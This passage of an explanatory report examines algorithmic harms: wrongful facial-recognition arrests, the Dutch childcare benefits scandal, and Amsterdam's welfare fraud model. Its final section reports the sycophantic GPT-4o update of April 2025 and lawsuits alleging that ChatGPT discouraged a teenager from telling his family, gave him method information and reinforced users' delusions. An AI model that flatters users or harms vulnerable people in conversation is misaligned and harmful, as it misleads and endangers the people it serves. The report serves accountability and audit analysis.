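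Such a line-up adds almost no evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing six faces with that video was likely to choose him too. Even a real eyewitness can mistake a lookalike for the culprit, and a face search finds lookalikes efficiently. The federation reports that in some cases officers increased the risk of a false identification by making remarks that encouraged witnesses to confirm the match.

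Police in Fargo, North Dakota, made a similar mistake in 2025 while looking for a woman who had withdrawn thousands of dollars with a fake military ID. A neighbouring force ran a surveillance image through software from Clearview AI, which collects face photographs from the internet. The software suggested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A Fargo detective then compared the footage with her driving licence photograph and social media accounts, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). This check relied on the same resemblance that had produced the match.

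Lipps had never been to North Dakota, but she spent more than five months in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 23 December 2025, and she left jail the next day, The Jerusalem Post reports. Her bank transactions showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Particle News' *Fargo police tighten facial recognition use after wrongful jailing from AI match* reports that detectives had not first sent the images to the state's intelligence centre. When they eventually did, its analysts found other possible suspects.

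The Fargo police chief found no sign of malice and attributed the failure to "maybe a lack of knowledge" or an oversight, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). He barred detectives from using the neighbouring force's software. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that unit commanders must now approve each search, which only state or federal bodies may run.

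None of these failures would appear in a laboratory test. NPL could have tested the Clearview software on millions of faces without learning that a detective in Fargo would fail to check bank records. A more accurate algorithm would produce fewer wrong suspects, but an officer who treats every match as proof would still arrest some of them.

### Records of how officers use a match

NPL explicitly excluded officers' review of candidate matches from its test. The Home Office still relied on that review when it argued that trained staff and manual checks protect the public from the software's bias. The Federation of American Scientists gives a good reason to doubt that protection: the software is often more accurate than people, and its mistakes tend to involve the hardest images, so a reviewer may not be able to correct them.

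The Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine how forces use retrospective facial recognition (RFR), and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the inspectors found investigators who "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators acted without enough other evidence, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Staff also searched with blurred pictures and pictures that contained several faces. CaraComp adds that forces did not always log their searches.

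This was a process audit, and it found the same weaknesses that US lawsuits had exposed, but apparently before anyone had been wrongly jailed. The ICO also audited several forces in 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator found inconsistent compliance and asked for better training, clearer responsibilities and fuller records. None of these audits can show how often false matches lead to wrongful arrests unless the forces keep the records needed to trace those arrests.

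Lawsuits show individual cases in much more detail. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, discovery helped establish that Detroit had no policy on face recognition when police arrested Williams and had not trained officers in its dangers. Under the June 2024 settlement, police need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they make an arrest. They also may not hold a photo line-up based on a match alone, and the department must review cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. That review could identify people who never sued because they never learned why police suspected them.

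Defendants can challenge a match only if they know about it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ruled that prosecutors had to give the defence information about the software, its error rates and the search that led to the defendant. Washington state requires agencies to disclose their use of face recognition to defendants before trial. These rules help only people who are charged, and many defendants plead guilty before trial. Research from Georgetown Law, summarised in the MacArthur Foundation's *The faults of forensic facial recognition*, found that courts had not applied the limits they usually place on forensic technology.

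The nine US cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many arrests followed a match. In the UK, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey describe. That is weak reassurance if some forces do not log their searches. The reports also leave out people whom police questioned but did not arrest, and mistakes by live cameras. Live cameras in London misidentified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, who says that officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

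## Opaque decisions: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's fraud model

The Dutch tax authority stopped thousands of parents' childcare benefits, accused them of fraud and demanded that they repay years of benefits, without explaining what they had done wrong. A risk score that the parents did not know existed helped officials choose which claims to check. These decisions were opaque because the parents could not find out the reasons or data behind them, and so could not contest them. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. By then Amsterdam had begun building its own model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city took most of the precautions that the tax authority had neglected, but still abandoned the model after a live trial in 2023.

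### From a risk score to a debt

The Netherlands reimburses part of what working and studying parents spend on childcare. The share ranges from 33.3% for families with high incomes to 96% for some with low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a family may have to repay some of it even if nobody has made a mistake.

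In 2013 the authority's benefits department began using a "risk classification model" to choose which claims to check. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later fined the finance minister over it. The regulator's decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), describes a self-learning algorithm that used dozens of indicators to estimate whether a claim might contain an error. The indicators included the number of children and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Being non-Dutch, in combination with other indicators, made a check more likely. The model counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. The department had added the nationality indicator because of what officials found in earlier checks.

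Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that an official reviewed each claim with a high score but received no information about why the score was high. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a claim. Officials asked the parents for more evidence, but when parents asked what was missing or wrong, the authority consistently refused to tell them.

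The authority could take back everything it had paid if a parent made a small error, such as not signing the childcare contract or paying their own share late or incompletely. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the state covers 96%, or €11,520. The parent owes the other €480 but pays only €400. If the benefit were reduced in proportion to the unpaid part of the bill, the parent would repay about €77. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay €11,520. A high-income family with the same bill would have received, and could lose, only €3,996, so the rule was harshest on the families with the least money.

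Officials could label a parent a fraudster for even a minor error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a finding of intent or gross negligence. Parents with this finding could not repay in instalments. Amnesty describes families who lost their homes, jobs and marriages.

### The algorithm's part in the harm

The score influenced whom the authority checked, but officials and the law determined what happened next. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) opens with Chermaine Leysner, who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay childcare benefits going back to 2008. The authority introduced the model a year later, so the algorithm cannot have caused that first demand, although her case is often told as a story about an algorithm.

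Discrimination also took place outside the model. Officials investigating organised fraud routinely looked up applicants' nationalities, including the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. The regulator found both this practice and the model's nationality indicator discriminatory. The department removed the indicator in October 2018 but did not formally decide to stop searching by nationality until June 2019.

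The all-or-nothing rule came from the authority's reading of the benefits law, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019. The authority also had a financial reason to be strict, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

If the authority had chosen claims at random, non-Dutch parents would have faced fewer checks, but a parent with an unsigned contract would still have owed thousands of euros. If it had kept the biased score but reclaimed only the amount each error affected, non-Dutch parents would still have faced more checks and delays, but far fewer families would have been ruined. The number of families harmed in the scandal therefore can't be used as the number harmed by the algorithm.

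### Who uncovered it

The parents were the first to notice. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of families who used a childminding agency it suspected of fraud, and the lawyer Eva González Pérez took up their cases. She could see that the authority had treated many of the agency's families the same way, which no single parent could have known.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in an internal memo that it had wronged these families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. That August the national ombudsman published a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The ombudsman and three other public bodies had already warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt.

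The scandal became national news in 2018, largely through reporting by the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. Members of parliament pressed ministers for documents, and parliament set up a committee of inquiry in July 2020. In December the committee concluded that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

In April 2017 the data protection regulator received a tip that the authority might be using applicants' dual nationality. The regulator's investigation was the closest thing to an audit of the model, and the regulator, unlike the parents, could demand information from the authority. It published its findings in July 2020, more than three years after the tip and nearly two years after the department removed the nationality indicator. In November 2021 it fined the minister €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality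 data: the indicator, the fraud searches, and the storage of Dutch citizens' second nationalities for no valid purpose.

Harms are often discovered only after a system is in use. *The Fall of an Algorithm* examines 40 campaigns against harmful systems and finds that most of the abandoned systems had already been in use. In one case, Arkansas used an algorithm to cut disabled people's home care hours. Nobody in the state could explain to one recipient why her hours had fallen, and it took three years and a court ruling to stop the state from using the system.

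### Counting and compensating the families

Estimates of the number of victims vary. Amnesty reported in October 2021 that 42,000 parents had come forward and that 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each. Journalists often put the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000, as in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The government's list of victims may include many people whom it never wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). At €30,000 or more each, their compensation would total at least €600 million. The ministry did not directly deny the report but said it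 could not establish a number without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry will not ask for the money back. Senior officials and ministers had ignored internal warnings about the problem, which also delayed help for the real victims.

The flat €30,000 payment that the government announced in early 2021 was meant to help families quickly. Amnesty criticised the scheme because it did not assess individual cases or compensate anyone for discrimination. Parents with greater losses can claim more, and these claims are now the slowest part of the process. The government has completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). It opened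 an online route for further damages last winter.

The other main route is through a foundation, which was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026. It needs to complete at least 675 a month to offer every eligible parent a settlement by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026)). At the September pace, the work would take until about mid-2029. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 warning, is now the minister responsible for compensation. In October she told parliament that the government expected to miss its deadline and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026)).

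The state's liability may also grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state responsible for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Other children may bring similar claims.

### What an audit could have shown

A code audit would have found the nationality indicator almost at once, because it was on the model's list of inputs. The authority could also have run a black-box audit by scoring pairs of invented claims that differed only in nationality. Outsiders could not run either audit because they did not know how the model worked and could not submit thousands of test claims.

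Neither audit would have uncovered the rest of the scandal, because people's ability to contest a decision depends on what happens after the software produces its output. Suppose two agencies use identical software and each wrongly stops payments to 100 families. The first tells each family which document is missing and restores the payments within a week. The second gives no reasons and rejects every objection. A test of the software's outputs would give both agencies the same error rates and impact ratios, although only the second leaves families in debt for years.

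In a process audit, an auditor could read a sample of decision letters, check whether they give reasons, and measure how many objections succeed and how long they take. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that audits should verify that people can obtain the relevant information, challenge the data, reach a responsible official and get a timely remedy. An auditor at the benefits department would have found that even the officials did not know why the model had selected the claims they were reviewing.

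The best Dutch example of a process audit came after the scandal. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and administration, drew up a list of basic requirements for algorithms because the government had none. It then tested nine algorithms at nine public bodies. Its report, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), found that three met all the requirements and six did not. The auditors had chosen algorithms with a large effect on people and a high risk of careless use, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all government algorithms would fail.

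The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) lists the three that passed, which assessed whether people were medically fit to drive, matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and checked benefit payments. The others failed mostly because they lacked safeguards. The police had never checked for bias in the system that predicted where crime would occur. The office responsible for passports could not independently verify that an algorithm bought from a supplier assessed photographs correctly. Six of the nine bodies did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data.

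The auditors found that the police would not have known if their system was biased, but did not establish that it was. The tax authority's benefits department, which had run the childcare model, was among the six because its housing benefit algorithm had weak security. That fault is real but has little to do with what went wrong in the childcare scandal.

The audit also had limited influence. The minister responsible for digital government promised action, but the auditors found the responses of the police and the migration service worrying. In a 2024 follow-up, they counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and that only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms.

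### The right to an explanation

European law now gives people some ways to learn the reasons for a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lets people ask what data an organisation holds about them. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When an organisation makes such a decision, the person affected can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

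An organisation can try to avoid these duties by having a human make the final decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited this defence in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided whether to lend. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a public body whose officials routinely follow a score, though probably not to one where the score only prompts a genuine review. The Dutch case is harder to classify because an official reviewed each claim, but only after the authority had suspended payments.

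In February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to know which of her data the check had used and how, in terms she could understand, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

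These rights help only people who know enough to use them, and the Dutch parents did not know that a model had scored them. The EU AI Act should partly solve this problem by requiring organisations that use AI in certain high-risk decisions, including decisions about public benefits, to tell the people concerned. Those people can then ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the assessment must identify the groups affected, the risks and the means of redress, but that the Act encourages involving those groups only "where appropriate".

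The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them while it completes standards and guidance. For uses such as benefits and credit, they will now apply from 2 December 2027. The delay does not formally cover the right to an explanation, but that right depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it will probably have little effect before then.

Meanwhile, the Dutch data protection regulator is trying to enforce the older law, the GDPR. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged the tax authority to plan how it would test its automated selection tools against Article 22. The tax authority submitted a plan on 1 December 2025, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) records, more than seven years after the GDPR took effect.

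### What a true explanation must contain

An explanation should give a person enough information to find and correct a mistake. A parent in the childcare benefits scandal needed to know that a model had selected the claim, which facts about the family had raised the score, what the official then found, which rule made that finding matter, and how to object. "Your claim has a high risk score" provides almost none of this information. An explanation such as "We selected you partly because you are not Dutch, and your contract has no signature" would have let the parent send a signed copy and complain about discrimination.

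Some models make the first part fairly easy. Amsterdam chose a type called an explainable boosting machine, which in its simplest form adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here b is a starting value, x₁ to x_k are facts about the applicant, and each f is the amount a fact adds to or subtracts from the total. Suppose the starting value is −0.4, earlier benefit claims add 0.3, having three registered addresses adds 0.5 and the applicant's savings subtract 0.1. The total is 0.3 and the risk score is 0.57. Amsterdam's threshold was 0.56, so the model would flag this person. If the applicant had only one address, and that added nothing, the total would be −0.2 and the score 0.45. The city could truthfully tell the applicant that the number of addresses had put the score over the threshold.

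Even a truthful explanation like this can mislead. The model was trained on past investigations, so the pattern may reflect caseworkers' suspicion of people who moved often, yet the applicant might conclude that people with three addresses make more mistakes on their forms. If migrants move more often than others, the number of addresses could also act as a proxy for migration background. The explanation does not show whether the calculation is fair, because checking that requires comparing many applicants.

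Developers often explain a more complex model with a second, simpler one that imitates it, and the imitation may give a reason that had no real influence on the result. An official's written reasons can also be unreliable if the official accepted the score and looked for a justification afterwards. Both problems are good reasons to check explanations against the system itself, for instance by changing the fact that supposedly mattered and running the model again. People should still be given reasons, because a parent who receives a wrong one can at least dispute it.

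### Smart Check and its tests

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers sent welfare applications they found suspicious to the investigations department, whose staff could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that software would flag fewer people, find more applications with real errors and treat groups more fairly.

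The city was unusually open about the project. When journalists at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, requested the code and documents in 2023, the city provided them at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing records on individuals, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that the city could have altered the results, though the journalists saw no sign of this. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier figures exactly.

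Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and earlier benefits. It did not use sex, nationality or age. The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. The city also followed the Court of Audit's framework, according to Smart Check's entry in the national algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*.

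Objections from the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes people on benefits, led the city to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show the same conflict between measures as the COMPAS crime-risk scores:

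| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread needless investigations evenly across groups.

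This choice is easy to defend, but it allows false positive rates to differ between groups. The share of a group wrongly flagged equals its false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate. The table implies that about 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. A model that wrongly flagged 14% of each group would meet the city's standard, but it would flag 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (0.14 / 0.53) and 35% of the non-Dutch ones (0.14 / 0.40).

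The initial bias was larger between Western and non-Western nationalities, with non-Western applicants almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. The retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of both groups. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

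The developers had corrected only the bias related to nationality. Lighthouse found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, already unfavourable to parents, grew after the correction. The city had not checked whether the model treated people with children differently. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

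### The live trial

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications. Staff still reviewed its flags and made the final decisions, but applicants could now be investigated. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

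The excess of flags has a plausible explanation. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data overestimates the risk. If the training data were evenly split and the true share among new applicants were 7%, the odds behind a score of 0.56 would need correcting as follows:

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

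These odds correspond to a probability of about 9%, so the model would flag many people who had probably done nothing wrong. Lighthouse points out that the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants, so the correction may have gone too far for them. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the trial included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the difference would not be statistically significant (z ≈ 1.8). Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, wanted about another 12 months to test and improve the model, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

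In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a trial in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The trial showed the city how the model performed on new applicants, which its earlier tests could not. But it also exposed those applicants to investigations prompted by a model that might be discriminating against them. A safer intermediate step would have been to score new applications for several months without showing caseworkers the results, then compare the scores with the caseworkers' findings. This would probably have revealed the excess of flags, but it would have shown less about errors, since nobody would have investigated people whom only the model had flagged. Hilde Weerts, a researcher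 on algorithmic fairness, says that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred (Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*). This is largely true of a system's effects on real applicants, but before the tax authority's model scored any claims, an auditor could have seen that it used nationality as an indicator.

The city's public register entry for Smart Check is still misleading. It marks the model as out of use, but also describes it as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. Both claims came from tests done before the trial, and both remained in the entry after an update in September 2025.

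The selection of applicants remained biased after the trial ended. Caseworkers are again choosing whom to investigate, and when the city measured their decisions for comparison, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

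## Chatbots and psychological harm: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

People harmed by a chatbot are harder to count than people wrongly flagged by Amsterdam's fraud model, which gave a definite result for each applicant. Each of a chatbot's replies may look harmless even if weeks of conversation leave the user worse off. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Most of OpenAI's checks had looked good. Families have since sued over suicides that they blame on ChatGPT, but no court has yet decided whether it caused any of them.

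### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model makes its answers look better, without improving them, by exploiting quirks in the people who judge them.

The cause lies in how companies train chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model first learns from examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight on each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

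Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, the totals are:

frank reply = 0.8 + 0.4w

flattering reply = 0.5 + 0.9w

The frank reply wins as long as w is below 0.6. Above that, training favours flattery, although nobody at the company intended it.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also included other changes, some of them to the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

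### The release and the withdrawal

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

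The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning from its experts and released the update because users liked it.

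The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. To reduce the flattery, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

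The withdrawal did not end the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why the checks missed it

The tests OpenAI required before releasing a model did not include one for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines said models should avoid it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. An auditor could, for example, ask a model the same questions while posing as users with opposite opinions, and count how often its answers change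 to match the user's opinion.

User approval had helped make the model sycophantic during training, and OpenAI then used approval in its A/B test to judge the result. This made the problem worse, because a more flattering model tends to do better on such a test. Approval was a proxy for benefit to users, and it failed where people liked responses that were bad for them.

The third weakness, which OpenAI admits in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the company relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up, for example, rates only one reply. Neither post gives the length of the conversations in the offline tests, so it is unclear how much testing longer conversations would have helped.

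Conversation length does affect other safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

Even without such degradation, short tests can miss rare failures. If one reply in 200 is dangerous, independently of the others, a conversation with two replies is safe 99% of the time. The chance of at least one dangerous reply in a conversation with 300 is:

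1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

A process audit could have found the missing test before the release by comparing OpenAI's guidelines with its list of tests. But the finding would have mattered only if OpenAI had been willing to act on it, and the company had just overruled its own testers. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good.

### Deaths, lawsuits and the question of cause

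By November 2025, Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues at The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and began discussing suicide with it in March 2025. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him information about a method.

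Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. The late-March version, which OpenAI later restored, was in use by the time he died. Investigators therefore need to know which version a person was using and when.

His parents sued in August 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Even if both claims are true, ChatGPT could still have harmed him, because someone already at risk can be harmed by a dangerous reply despite receiving many good ones. But evidence of a dangerous reply would not prove that he would have lived without it.

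Other families later sued. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises a complaint in which relatives of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve cases. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion to combine the cases described five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records.

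By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor, romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he spoke of suicide. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). A filter that checks messages one at a time would have no reason to flag either word. Habib died six months after OpenAI announced better safeguards for users in distress. If the allegations are true, those safeguards did not work in his case.

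Much of the argument in court so far is about whether ChatGPT is a product. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, to which those rules would not apply. The families reply that choices such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate are design defects. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's position with an earlier case in which a court treated a chatbot as a product.

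Megan Garcia brought that case in Florida over the death of her son. She sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed almost all of her claims to proceed (Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*). At that early stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Tech Justice Law, whose director represented Garcia, therefore goes too far in reading the ruling as establishing that the chatbot is a product and that its output is not protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided what had caused the deaths.

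Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, and people with unsettled claims must seek payment alongside its other creditors. The cases may have set a useful precedent for other families, but they produced no finding on whether a chatbot can cause a suicide.

A federal case against OpenAI, also at an early stage, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. Courthouse News reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit while a similar one went through the state courts. He did not rule on the cause of the deaths.

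Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to build dependency. A state can generally win a case about misleading claims without proving that the product caused a particular death, so these suits are easier to prove than the families'. But a state's victory would be little evidence of how many people ChatGPT has hurt.

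### How many users are in crisis

Lawsuits cannot show how common such conversations are, but OpenAI can at least estimate this from its records. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that before 2025 its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gave the company's first estimates of how many users show signs of mental distress or emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the percentages correspond to about 1.2 million, 560,000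 and 1.2 million people.

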